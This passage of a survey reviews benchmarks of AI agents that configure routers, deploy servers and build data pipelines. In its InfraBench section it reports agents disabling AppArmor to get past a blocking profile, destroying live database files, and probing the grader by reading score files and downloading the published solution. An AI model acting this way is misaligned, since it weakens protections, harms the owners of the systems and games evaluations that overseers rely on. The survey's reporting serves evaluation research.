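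Asking about every rule in a long list would take many such questions, so Mondal and colleagues use a binary search. The first rule that matches an input handles it. After the user adds a rule S\*, every input must either keep its old rule or go to S\*, and only inputs that S\* matches can go to it. A single position for S\* works only if every matching input that should keep its old rule has an old rule higher in the list than those of the inputs that should go to S\*. If these conditions hold, the program can ask about the middle rule among those that overlap S\*, discard half of them and repeat. With 100 overlapping rules there are 101 possible positions, and seven questions are enough. If what the user wants breaks the last condition, she needs more than one new rule.

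The problem matters in practice because real access lists contain overlapping rules. In a large cloud provider's network, Mondal and colleagues found overlaps in 69 of 237 access lists, and 48 of those 69 had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7 per cent of 11,088 access lists had rules that overlapped and conflicted. That figure falls to 18.6 per cent if we exclude pairs in which one rule's range lies entirely inside the other's. Engineers often write such pairs on purpose, for example to permit one machine and then deny everyone else. But the guest Wi-Fi rule also belongs to such a pair, so the lower figure probably leaves out some cases in which an agent would need to ask.

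Clarify is at an early stage. It works only on route maps and can compare only the top and bottom of a list. Its developers tried it on a small invented network with 14 route maps, which they call a "toy demonstration". GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time, and the user answered 17 questions. The developers considered letting the model ask the questions, but thought a program could compare two precise candidate configurations more reliably.

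*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Xumi, a system that handles conflicts differently. Xumi follows the common practice of putting new rules at the top, which by itself would cut off the till. But it first lists all the conflicts with existing rules, and the operator describes in ordinary language which traffic should keep its old treatment. To avoid false alarms, Xumi ignores traffic that an earlier rule already decides and rules on interfaces that the traffic never crosses. It also gives the model a table of local names, because a model can't work out on its own which address range a company means by "guest Wi-Fi".

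With GPT-4o, Xumi correctly translated 98.5 per cent of requests for a campus network and 90 per cent for a cloud network before any feedback, and all of them after at most three rounds. The operator still reviews every translation, but the remaining work is small compared with current practice. Alibaba has reported that deploying one new access policy in its wide-area network can take about a week.

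### Agents on emulated routers

Testing an agent on a working network could disrupt it, so researchers use emulators, which run router software on ordinary computers. The first benchmarks made little use of them. According to *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), NetConfEval (2024) mostly compared a model's answers with prepared ones, for tasks such as translating a requirement into a formal specification. NetLLMBench (2024) ran the model's commands in an emulator, but only to check the finished answer, so the model couldn't inspect the network, see what had gone wrong and try again.

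*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) lets agents work in a loop and generates new tasks for each evaluation, so that models cannot have memorised the answers. Agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old models, averaged between 13 and 38 per cent on large, realistic tasks. NetArena scores safety separately from correctness and checks it after every step, so an agent that breaks one link while repairing another fails the safety check even if the final network works. Liu and colleagues object that NetArena's routing tasks use a single router with Linux commands, while companies run many routers with a vendor's own command language.

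NetConfArena, which Liu and colleagues built to fill this gap, runs vendors' router software in the emulator GNS3. The agent gets a goal in ordinary language and a description of the network. Its five actions are reading a router's configuration, applying commands, running diagnostic commands such as `ping`, waiting for the routers to exchange routes, and submitting. After it submits, or after 20 turns, hidden tests check how the network behaves, for example whether a router sends traffic for a certain range of addresses to the right neighbour. The tests don't require particular commands, since different configurations can produce the same behaviour.

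One successful run shows why the agent needs the diagnostic commands. Four routers running RIP form a square, in which Core links to Aria and Brick, and both link to Eason. The agent has to make all traffic for one of Core's networks enter through the link from Brick. It configures Core to add five hops to the hop count it announces to Aria, so that Aria's direct path to Core looks longer than the detour through Eason and Brick.

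The agent must also stop Eason from reaching a second network. It sets that network's hop count to 16, which RIP treats as unreachable, but applies this to the announcements from Core to Aria. Core accepts the command and deletes the earlier setting, because it can hold only one such setting for each interface and direction. Several turns later, the agent reads the routing tables and finds that Aria is using the direct link again and can no longer reach the second network, while Eason can still reach it through Brick. The agent restores the first setting, moves the block to Eason, confirms the result with `ping` and submits on turn 19. The routers had also rejected two other commands, and the agent corrected each on the next turn.

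Liu and colleagues wrote 96 task templates based on vendor manuals, tutorials and practice labs, and made five versions of each with different addresses and names. They ran the resulting 480 tasks on four models, each with and without thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts), for a total of 3,840 runs.

| Model | Thinking | Average test score | Pass rate | Ran out of turns | Submitted without configuring |
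|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | No | 0.337 | 0.046 | 83.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 0.457 | 0.094 | 44.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 0.656 | 0.233 | 47.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 0.728 | 0.421 | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 0.914 | 0.656 | 35.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 0.933 | 0.794 | 24.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 0.961 | 0.852 | 23.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 0.862 | 0.738 | 13.1% | 7.9% |

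The test score is the share of a task's tests that the network passes, while the pass rate is the share of tasks in which the network passes every test. The best setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking, had a test score of 0.961 but a pass rate of 85.2 per cent, so about one network in seven failed at least one test. With V4 Flash without thinking, one in three did, even though its test score was above 0.9. The pass rate is the more useful number because a company that asks for five offices to be connected needs all five to work.

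With thinking turned off, most of V4 Pro's failures came from the turn limit. It ran out of turns in 23.5 per cent of runs, and in about half of those the network already passed every test. The other half made up roughly three-quarters of its failed tasks. A higher limit might have let some of these runs succeed, but Liu and colleagues did not try one.

Thinking helped the other three models but lowered V4 Pro's test score by almost ten points. The researchers read the runs in which V4 Pro submitted without configuring anything and found that it sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, although the interface allows only one. After the error message, it submitted the unchanged network instead of sending the actions one at a time. These runs could explain about three-quarters of the drop. The weakness therefore has more to do with how the model uses this harness than with its knowledge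 of networks, and a harness that blocked submission until a change had been made would probably prevent much of the drop.

Liu and colleagues sort the failures into four types:

- Knowledge deficiency means that the agent doesn't know the protocol or command. Asked to combine several RIP routes into one announcement, an agent used a workaround that belongs to BGP and OSPF, although RIP has its own command for this.
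- Unproductive hesitation means that the agent keeps checking without making progress. In a BGP task, one agent read the same summaries again and again and never finished setting up the connections.
- Premature abandonment means that the agent gives up after an unexpected error, as V4 Pro did when thinking.
- Specification deviation means that the agent changes something the task had fixed. One agent replaced the given addresses with a scheme of its own, which was consistent but not what the task asked for.

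A harness can catch the last of these by comparing each proposed command with the addresses in the task, which requires no knowledge of routing. Liu and colleagues suggest this check but have not tested it.

The benchmark also shows why comparing texts is a poor way to grade configurations. Turning on thinking raised V4 Flash's pass rate from 65.6 to 79.4 per cent, yet its commands resembled the reference answers slightly less. The behavioural tests, however, check for unwanted effects only if the task explicitly forbids them, so a network can pass while also announcing routes to outsiders who should never see them. The networks are small, and the tasks don't cover equipment from several vendors or ways to undo a change. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 models, so the results give no direct evidence about models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

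In NetAgentBench, Twabi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and two Qwen3 coding models on five tasks at the levels of Cisco's professional exams: a basic RIP network, two OSPF tasks and two BGP tasks. Each run could last up to 100 turns or 30 minutes. GPT-5 did best but succeeded in only 24 per cent of runs, while the others managed between 5.3 and 12 per cent. GPT-5 solved the RIP task 60 per cent of the time, the OSPF tasks 13.3 per cent and the BGP tasks 16.7 per cent. Its OSPF and BGP results differ by only one run, with four and five successes out of 30, although Twabi and colleagues explain at length why OSPF should be harder. They also state that they repeated each task 25 times, but their total of 75 runs per model works out at 15 per task.

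GPT-5 had the highest rate of what Twabi and colleagues call meltdowns, at 38.7 per cent. They attribute this mainly to destructive spirals, in which the agent issues at least three destructive commands within five consecutive commands. Their definition is broad, however, because it also counts ten diagnostic commands in a row, and the stronger agents in NetConfArena spent more than half of their actions on diagnosis. Destructive spirals are more worrying because each destructive command could interrupt somebody's connection on a live network.

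GPT-5's 24 per cent and V4 Pro's 85 per cent are hard to compare because V4 Pro is a newer model and the two benchmarks use different tasks, router software and harnesses. NetAgentBench's results also depend heavily on its five tasks, while NetConfArena's 96 templates give a steadier average. Even so, a model that fails a basic exercise two times in five is not ready to work unattended. Finding out how much of the difference between the scores is due to the models would require running a current frontier model on both benchmarks.

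### Reading a network before changing it

An agent has to understand how a network currently works before it can change it safely. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (Frigo, Saladino and colleagues, 2026) tests this understanding separately from the ability to make changes. Its framework, NetLLMeval, has models answer ten questions about each of six emulated networks, such as whether two machines connect directly or which path a packet takes between them. The emulator provides the correct answers. The models only read configuration files and don't change anything, so their scores don't measure whether they would write good commands.

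Frigo and colleagues combined ten models with four procedures for using them, which they call solvers. They repeated every combination ten times, for 24,000 runs in total. The simplest solver puts all the configuration files into one prompt. Another adds a reasoning step first. A guided solver has the model classify the question, then uses ordinary software to select the relevant files. The most elaborate solver, the planner, lets the model choose which files to open, checks whether it has collected enough to answer, and sends it back for more if not.

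The solver made a large difference for some models. Ministral 3, which has 14 billion parameters and runs on a single workstation, answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly with the simplest solver and 88 per cent with the planner, matching the best result of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. This matters to companies that don't want to send a map of their network to an outside provider. But the planner hurt weaker models. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 34 to 11 per cent because it never opened a file and often returned nothing. Nemotron 3 Nano, half that size, rose from 24 to 77 per cent with the guided solver, which doesn't require the model to use tools.

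The planner also used about 30,800 tokens per question, compared with 5,700 for the guided solver. Using more compute did not by itself lead to better answers. Most models that used the planner's tools made more calls in the runs they got wrong than in those they got right. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, the two largest models, scored at least 80 per cent with every solver, so a company that uses a strong model gains little from an elaborate solver for this kind of question.

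### Formal verification and synthesis

Network engineers had tools for catching mistakes long before language models arrived. A formal verifier such as Batfish reads the configuration files of all the routers, calculates how they would forward packets, and checks whether certain properties hold. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, use four kinds:

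| Property | Meaning | Example in the mug shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability(r, p) | Traffic from router r can reach address range p | The warehouse can reach the order database |
| Isolation(r, p) | Traffic from r cannot reach p | The guest Wi-Fi cannot |
| Waypointing(r, p, w) | Traffic from r to p always passes through router w | Web requests pass through the firewall |
| LoadBalancing(r, p, n) | Traffic from r to p is spread over n paths | Two links share the traffic to the server room |

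A verifier gives a stronger assurance than a test. A failed `ping` from one guest's laptop shows only that one machine could not reach the database with one kind of packet. A verifier can cover all 256 guest addresses and every port in a single calculation, before anyone touches a router. But it guarantees only the properties that somebody wrote down, and only as far as its model of the routers is accurate. Protogeros and colleagues say that incomplete protocol support and inaccurate models have held back the use of these tools. An emulator can run the vendor's real software, including quirks such as the setting that Core deleted, but as *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2025) notes of simulation in general, it offers no formal guarantee.

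Synthesis tools generate the configuration from a formal specification. If the tool and its model of the network are correct, the result meets the specification. Mondal and colleagues, in their disambiguation paper, explain why engineers still write much of the configuration by hand. Some tools require them to learn a special language, others require them to fill in templates, and a few have to regenerate the entire configuration after a small change. A language model avoids these drawbacks because it accepts requests in English and can write a single rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule is right.

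The two approaches therefore complement each other. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, recommends that the model interpret the request and propose a configuration, while synthesis and checking tools decide whether it is correct. An early study of this combination, *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (Mondal, Tang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 alone made "egregious errors". When verifiers sent it precise error reports, it produced configurations that passed verification in two tasks, with some human help. It needed one message from a person for every ten automatic ones to translate a configuration from Cisco's language to that of another vendor, Juniper, and one for every six to implement a policy that stops a network from carrying traffic between outside networks.

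Later systems convert the checker's findings into instructions. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025), for instance, turns a report that two routers have not connected into an instruction to define the missing neighbour, with the parameters it requires. The loop repeats until the checker accepts the configuration or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

Without such a loop, models do much worse on large networks. Protogeros and colleagues built Cornetto, a set of 231 broken networks with between 20 and 754 devices and up to eight simultaneous faults. The model receives the network map, the faulty files and a list of the properties that fail, and proposes a repair. Batfish then checks whether the repair has restored those properties and whether it has broken any others. The best of nine models fully repaired only 25 per cent of the networks. On average, models restored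 up to 60 per cent of the lost behaviour, but they often introduced new faults, and their results got worse as the networks grew. NetConfArena's higher scores come from small networks on which the agent could see the effect of each command, so they are a poor predictor of how a model would perform with hundreds of routers.

In a repair, the configuration from before the fault defines what is correct, so Cornetto can derive its properties from it automatically. But when the shop's owner asks for something new, somebody has to write the property. If the model writes both the rule and the property, the two can share a mistake that the verifier will not catch, as with the plan and the file in MACOG. Clarify has the user check the property by hand, which is feasible for one rule but would be tedious for a whole network.

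Before the agent blocks the guest Wi-Fi, a verifier can calculate which of the old properties the new rule would break. Putting the rule at the top of the list would disconnect the till from the order database, and the agent can ask the owner about that before it changes the router.

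## Setting up servers and deploying applications

With the network in place, the mug shop still has only an empty server. The agent has to update the operating system, install the database and the web server, package the application in a container and configure Kubernetes to run it. Almost every step returns a response within seconds, but the response usually confirms only that a command ran. Somebody still has to test whether the shop will keep working after a reboot or during a Christmas sale.

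### From an empty server to a running shop

The agent logs in over SSH, an encrypted connection that gives it a command line on the server. It installs updates, then uses the command `mount` to attach a second disk for the order database. The disk works at once, but Linux won't attach it again after a reboot unless the agent has also added it to `/etc/fstab`. Otherwise, the database's folder is empty after the reboot, and the database can't read the orders.

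Starting a program involves a similar trap:

```
systemctl start mugshop     # starts the shop now
systemctl enable mugshop    # starts it after every reboot
```

If the agent runs only the first command, the shop comes online and a test request succeeds, but the shop stays offline after the first security update that reboots the machine.

Next, the agent configures the web server, checks the configuration file's syntax and requests the shop's front page. A successful response shows only that the page loads for one customer. By default, PostgreSQL accepts about a hundred connections at once, so if every page request opens its own, requests will start to fail when about a hundred customers load pages at the same time.

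To package the shop, the agent writes a Dockerfile, the list of steps for building a container image:

```
FROM python:3.13-slim
WORKDIR /app
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
USER 1000
CMD ["gunicorn", "--bind", "0.0.0.0:8000", "shop:app"]
```

The build starts from a ready-made image with Python, copies in the shop's code, installs the libraries it needs and switches to an account without administrator rights. The last line starts the shop. If a library's name is wrong, the build stops and the agent sees the line that failed, but other mistakes don't stop the build. If the address were `127.0.0.1` instead of `0.0.0.0`, the shop would accept requests only from inside its own container. When Kubernetes replaces a container, it discards the files inside, including any photographs the shop saved there.

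The agent then writes a manifest, the file that describes to Kubernetes what should run. This is the part that matters here:

```
replicas: 2
template:
  spec:
    containers:
    - name: shop
      image: registry.example.com/mug-shop:1.4
      resources:
        limits: { memory: 256Mi }
      readinessProbe:
        httpGet: { path: /ready, port: 8000 }
      livenessProbe:
        httpGet: { path: /alive, port: 8000 }
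        initialDelaySeconds: 5
```

Kubernetes will run two copies of the shop and kill any copy that uses more than 256 megabytes of memory. A copy may exceed that limit only when many customers are shopping. After running `kubectl apply`, the agent sees that Kubernetes has created the deployment, but this means only that Kubernetes has stored the description, so the agent has to check the copies themselves. It may find `ImagePullBackOff`, which means that Kubernetes can't download the image, or `CrashLoopBackOff`, which means that the program keeps stopping soon after it starts.

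The two probes are health checks, which Kubernetes repeats every ten seconds by default. It sends no customer requests to a copy that fails the readiness check, and it restarts a copy that fails the liveness check three times in a row. Suppose the shop needs 40 seconds to load its catalogue. Kubernetes makes the first liveness check after 5 seconds and the third after about 25. All three fail, so Kubernetes restarts the shop, which never finishes loading. On a faster test machine the shop might load in ten seconds, and nobody would notice the mistake. A health check can also be too lenient. If `/ready` always returns success, Kubernetes keeps sending customer requests to a shop that has lost its database.

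### Testing again after a restart and under load

| Step | What the agent sees | What may be wrong | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The disk is attached | It is missing from `/etc/fstab` | Reboot the server |
| Services | The page loads | There are too few database connections | Send many requests at once |
| Container | The image builds | The shop saves its data inside the container | Replace the container |
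| Manifest | The deployment exists | It depends on a password the agent entered by hand | Rebuild everything from the files |
| Health checks | Both copies are ready | The check always succeeds | Switch off the database |

An agent should therefore run its tests, run them again after restarting the system, and then run them once more while simulated customers use the shop. Rebuilding the system from the files that define it is a stricter test than restarting it, because a restart keeps everything on the disk, including changes that were never recorded in those files.

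*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) grades agents by such a rebuild. Of its 136 tasks, 37 require a single container image, 43 require several containers on one machine and 56 require a deployment on Kubernetes. In 66 tasks the agent starts with the application's code and a specification, and in the other 70 it repairs a configuration that the researchers deliberately broke.

One specification describes what a stockroom service must do and leaves the agent to decide how. The service's `/ready` page must return success only while the database can serve the catalogue. A part that someone adds must still be there after the container is replaced, and the database must refuse a wrong password. A monitoring program must be able to read the number of requests.

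It works in a sandbox with a shell, usually for at most 40 tool calls. When it submits, the harness collects only the configuration files, destroys the environment and builds a new one from the files. Programs then check four layers: whether the images build, whether the containers become ready and stay ready, whether the application behaves as specified, and whether the deployment respects limits such as image size and a ban on plaintext passwords. If b, r, e and c stand for these layers in order, each 1 for a full pass and 0 otherwise, the score is

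s = 0.25 (b + br + bre + brc)

Because the later terms also include b and r, a deployment that builds but never becomes ready scores 0.25, however good the rest of its configuration is. Only a score of 1 counts as solved.

Ding and colleagues also ran three programs that use no model, and none of them solved a task. One, which submits a minimal server that answers on the right port, still averaged 0.44. In an early version of the benchmark, the specifications contained 58 of the 61 values in the hidden checks, and a program that merely copied those values into configuration files solved the pilot tasks. They discarded those results and rewrote the specifications.

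| Model | Solved | From scratch | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 62.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 57.6% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 59.1% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 50.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 42.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 51.5% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 36.4% | 68.6% |

Each model had one attempt per task, and the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is more interesting because every model scored higher on repair. Repair may be easier in general, since a broken configuration already contains most of the right answer, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove it.

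Of the 313 failed attempts, 52 failed at the build. The rest built successfully but failed later, 110 at readiness, 97 at behaviour and 54 at the specification's limits. The models did slightly better on monitoring than on images or Kubernetes, although the researchers had expected monitoring to be hardest because an alert has to go off during a fault and stay silent otherwise. All seven models failed on the same ten tasks, seven of which required a single image. Claude Opus 5, which was not among the seven models, had solved older versions of four of these tasks in a separate trial in July 2026.

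Of the 226 attempts that ended at the limit on tool calls or time, 123 had files that already passed every check. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept working on emulated router networks that already passed.

One junior engineer also tried 25 of the tasks by directing Sonnet 5 through Claude Code and solved 23, while Sonnet 5 alone had solved 18. The difference could come from the engineer's judgement, the richer harness, or both, and with one person and 25 tasks it could also be chance.

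### Restarts and leftovers

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's system running and inspects it. In most of its 12 tasks, the agent must recover a failed system or correct settings that have drifted apart. In one, it must deploy Ceph, a storage system that spreads data over many machines. The agent has full administrator rights and typically 30 minutes. InfraBench is unrelated to Pulumi's unpublished benchmark of the same name and to SWE-InfraBench, which tests edits to CDK code.

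The design includes checks immediately after the work, under sustained load, after a restart, and after anything that should no longer be there has been removed. Individual tasks use only some of these checks, and Gao and colleagues report no separate result for those under load.

The evaluation covered 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code did best, with a mean score of 89.2 per cent, but only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8 per cent) were perfect. Grok 4.5 in Cursor's command-line harness came second, with a mean of 84.3 per cent and 27 perfect attempts. The mean includes partial credit and gives more weight to checks that few attempts pass, so an agent that passes seven of eight checks but fails the hardest can get about half the marks.

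Across all combinations, agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 per cent of those on whether the work survived a restart or a reapplied configuration, and 38.9 per cent of those on cleanup. These checks come from different tasks, so the figures don't show how the same repairs fared at each stage. The cleanup figure rests on only two tasks. In one, from a real incident at a university computing centre, the agents usually restored the service but left a marker that the incident was still open, and they passed 1 of 54 cleanup checks. In the other, they passed 44 per cent and left behind installation debris and outdated scheduler limits. Every combination left something unfinished in at least one attempt.

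The Ceph task is the only one that resembles setting up the mug shop from scratch, and it was among the hardest. Fourteen of the 18 combinations averaged less than half the marks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model with a perfect average, but in one attempt it broadly disabled AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files and functions each program may use, because a single AppArmor profile was blocking it. That attempt still got full marks in the checks of the finished system, so testing only the result would have missed the weakened protection.

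Gao and colleagues found this by having a language model review the command logs. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, though logs were missing for some attempts and an unflagged command isn't necessarily safe. Three commands destroyed files, including live copies of a database. Another 22 probed the grading system. One combination ran the grading script and read the files containing its scores, and another downloaded the published solution twice. The researchers kept these attempts in the results. The 22 probing commands cast doubt mainly on the scores for one database task, where 19 of them occurred.

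Spending more did not reliably improve results. Running all 36 attempts cost about $15 with Grok 4.5, $58 with Fable 5 and $194 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 23 of the 36 perfectly and took 1,630 steps in one attempt.

### Faults that appear slowly

A restart test can miss faults that need time or heavy use to develop. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a file server that never releases large downloads from memory. The server runs out of memory after enough of them, but an agent that tests it with a small file will see nothing wrong.

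Their benchmark includes 34 monitoring tasks of this kind. The agent gets a running program without its source code and has to use standard tools such as `top`, which lists how much memory and processor time each program uses, to identify any problem. Some programs are healthy, and the agent has to recognise that too. The best combination of agent and model, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, was right in about a fifth of the tasks.

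In 37 per cent of the failures, the agent took a single reading instead of watching the program over time. In another 26 per cent, it answered without finishing the diagnosis. In others, it took readings 10 to 60 seconds apart and missed short bursts of processor use. The models date from 2025, so the scores are old. A harness could also remove much of the difficulty by recording memory use every second and giving the agent the finished series.

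Monitoring is one of four parts of DevOps-Gym, which draws more than 700 tasks from over 30 Java and Go projects. The same combination passed 51.9 per cent of the tasks on building and configuring software, 23.9 per cent on fixing bugs and 13.9 per cent on writing tests for the fixes. On the building tasks, Sonnet 4 passed 42.6 per cent in the OpenHands harness but only 5.6 per cent in the Aider harness, so the score depended heavily on the software around the model.

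Tang and colleagues also chained the four parts together, so the agent had to repair the build, find the fault in the running program, fix it and write a test for the fix. No agent completed a chain, mostly because of the monitoring step. The benchmark leaves out cloud services and Kubernetes clusters, so it covers the software on the shop's server more than the server itself.

### Terminal-Bench and newer models

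Terminal-Bench, the best-known test of agents at a command line, covers the models that companies released in September 2026, which none of these three studies tested. According to Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors, each task runs in its own container and comes with a human-written solution and tests that check the container's final state. An agent gets no credit for a task if any test fails.

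Systems administration is only one part of Terminal-Bench. Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the tasks in version 2.0 as ranging from basic operating-system work to server management and software engineering. Version 3.0 includes subjects further from systems administration, such as deep learning, finance, accounting and mathematics (Shaw, 2026, *Terminal-Bench 3.0*).

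| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully chosen tasks | |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Corrections to 28 tasks | 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks from seven fields | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, about 20 revised | 44.5% |

Fable 5's score fell by 50 points between two versions of Terminal-Bench, so a score means little without the version number. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 tasks for version 2.1, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 12.1 per cent. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task an eight-hour time limit, because agents had been running out of time, and removed two tasks that all the latest models solved every time. The team now raises the first digit of the version number whenever a change requires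 running the models again, which is why version 4.0 followed 3.0.

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* had these results in October 2026:

| Model | Harness | Solved | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 64.8% ± 3.1 | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 61.8% ± 2.9 | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 58.2% ± 2.8 | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 58.2% ± 3.1 | $600 |
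| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 57.9% ± 3.8 | $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 53.9% ± 3.2 | $6,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 12.4% ± 3.1 | $9,600 |

Anthropic reports 66.4 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 57.9 per cent for Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 60 per cent. All three figures are within the leaderboard's margins. GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra at less than a fifth of the cost.

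These scores are a poor guide to which model would set up a server well. Sonnet 5 solved only 12.4 per cent of the tasks, fewer than GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, yet it solved more tasks than either on FDE-Bench. The leaderboard also combines all subjects into one score. Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate benchmark from Alibaba, would be a better guide because system administration is one of its eight equally weighted categories and each task has 28 tests on average.

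Opus 5.5's solve rate on version 4.0 was 20 percentage points higher than that of Fable 5, the model that led InfraBench, so Opus 5.5 would probably deploy and repair systems more reliably. It is harder to predict whether it would also finish cleaning up, because Fable 5 left cleanup unfinished even though it restored most of the systems it worked on.

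## Building data pipelines and running databases

Once the mug shop is running, its owner wants to know which customers spend the most. The shop's PostgreSQL database holds the orders, but an outside payment service holds the payments. A data pipeline copies both into one place and combines them, often every night. In an extract-load-transform (ELT) pipeline, a program extracts the data from each source and loads it unchanged into a data warehouse, a database designed for analysis. Queries inside the warehouse then transform the copies into a table with one row per customer and a column for revenue.

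Building even this small table takes an agent through most of the technology stack. The agent needs a network route and a password to reach the order database, a key for the payment service's API, an account that can write to the warehouse, and settings for the program that copies the data. It also has to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, to calculate the revenue. A mistake in one layer may show up only in another. For example, if the copying program misses half the payments, the query still runs but revenue looks low.

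The two sources may also identify customers differently. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* that company data is often spread over several database systems with inconsistent references. The shop's customer 17 might be `cus_9f3` at the payment service, so the agent has to match them using something both systems record, such as the order number.

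### From connection details to a finished table

Jin, Zhu and Kang (2025), in *ELT-Bench*, had agents build 100 such pipelines from start to finish. The pipelines draw on 835 source tables and should produce 203 data models, which are finished tables like the one with revenue per customer. Sixty of the pipelines combine five kinds of source: a PostgreSQL database, a MongoDB database, a web API, cloud file storage and plain files. The agent starts in a sandbox with the connection details, descriptions of the source tables and the target columns, and documentation for the tools. It then works through these steps:

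1. It writes Terraform code that describes each source, the warehouse and the connections between them. In this case Terraform creates settings in Airbyte, an open-source program that copies data, instead of servers in a cloud.
2. It runs `terraform apply` and finds the identifiers of the new connections in the output.
3. It starts the copying jobs through Airbyte's API and waits until all the tables have arrived in Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse.
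4. It sets up a project in dbt, a tool that runs SQL queries in a warehouse and saves the results as tables. It writes a query for each data model and runs `dbt run`.
5. It looks at the finished tables, because dbt can report success for a table that is wrong.

Jin and colleagues measure loading and transformation separately. A pipeline passes the loading stage if every table in Snowflake has as many rows as its source, even if the values in those rows are wrong. The transformation score is the share of the 203 data models in which every expected column matches the reference answer. This is a strict test because a data model has about 12 columns on average.

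The best agent in the original study combined Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the Spider-Agent harness. It loaded 57 per cent of the pipelines but got only 3.9 per cent of the data models right, and each pipeline cost $4.30 and took 89 steps. Three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, loaded none. Results also varied between attempts. GPT-4o loaded 57 per cent of the pipelines at least once in five attempts, but no pipeline loaded on all five.

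Many loading failures happened because an agent wrote code before reading the documentation. In 27 tasks, GPT-4o read the documentation before writing the Terraform code, and it configured the Snowflake password correctly in 21 of them. In the other 73 tasks, it wrote the code first and configured the password correctly in only 6. When Terraform rejected a wrong resource name, the agent opened the documentation but corrected only that name. Airbyte's Terraform plug-in, unlike the one for AWS, ignores settings it doesn't recognise, so a misplaced password caused no error until the pipeline failed.

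### A newer model and a corrected benchmark

In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, including Jin, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept SWE-Agent, a harness from the original study. They then corrected faults in the benchmark and graded the newer model again.

| Harness and model | Benchmark | Pipelines loaded | Data models correct |
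|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 37% | 1% |
| Spider-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 57% | 3.9% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | 96% | 22.7% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected | 96% | 32.5% |

Loading is therefore close to solved, at least for these sources and tools. To find out why so many transformations still failed, Zanoli and colleagues examined 81 tasks in which the agent had produced tables that did not pass, with 660 columns that did not match the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.5 looked for the cause of each mismatch by writing alternative queries and running them on the source data, and a data engineer checked all of its reports.

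The benchmark was at fault for 218 of the 660 columns, or 33 per cent. In most of these, the grading program rejected a correct answer because of its format. For example, the agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, while the reference answer was 4.41 per cent. Another 30 columns had reference values that no reasonable query could produce. One was supposed to mark posts by the "most influential user", but its values matched only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who ranked 306th. Three engineers wrote their own queries for these 30 columns. On average, two engineers agreed on only 58 per cent, so Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns.

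They kept 32 columns with ambiguous descriptions, such as the matches a football team won in "the 2010 season", which could mean the season starting in 2009 or in 2010. They argue that agents should be able to handle unclear requests, but an agent in the sandbox cannot ask anyone which season was meant.

Zanoli and colleagues report that 82.7 per cent of the 81 tasks contained at least one benchmark error. This figure overstates how many failures the benchmark caused, because the agent also made its own errors in most of those tasks. On the original benchmark, 157 of the 203 data models failed, and correcting the benchmark turned 20 of those failures, about one in eight, into passes. A few more correct answers probably still fail, since engineers accepted at least 7 of 15 sampled columns that the corrected grading program rejects. Still, the agent's own mistakes account for most of the remaining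 failures.

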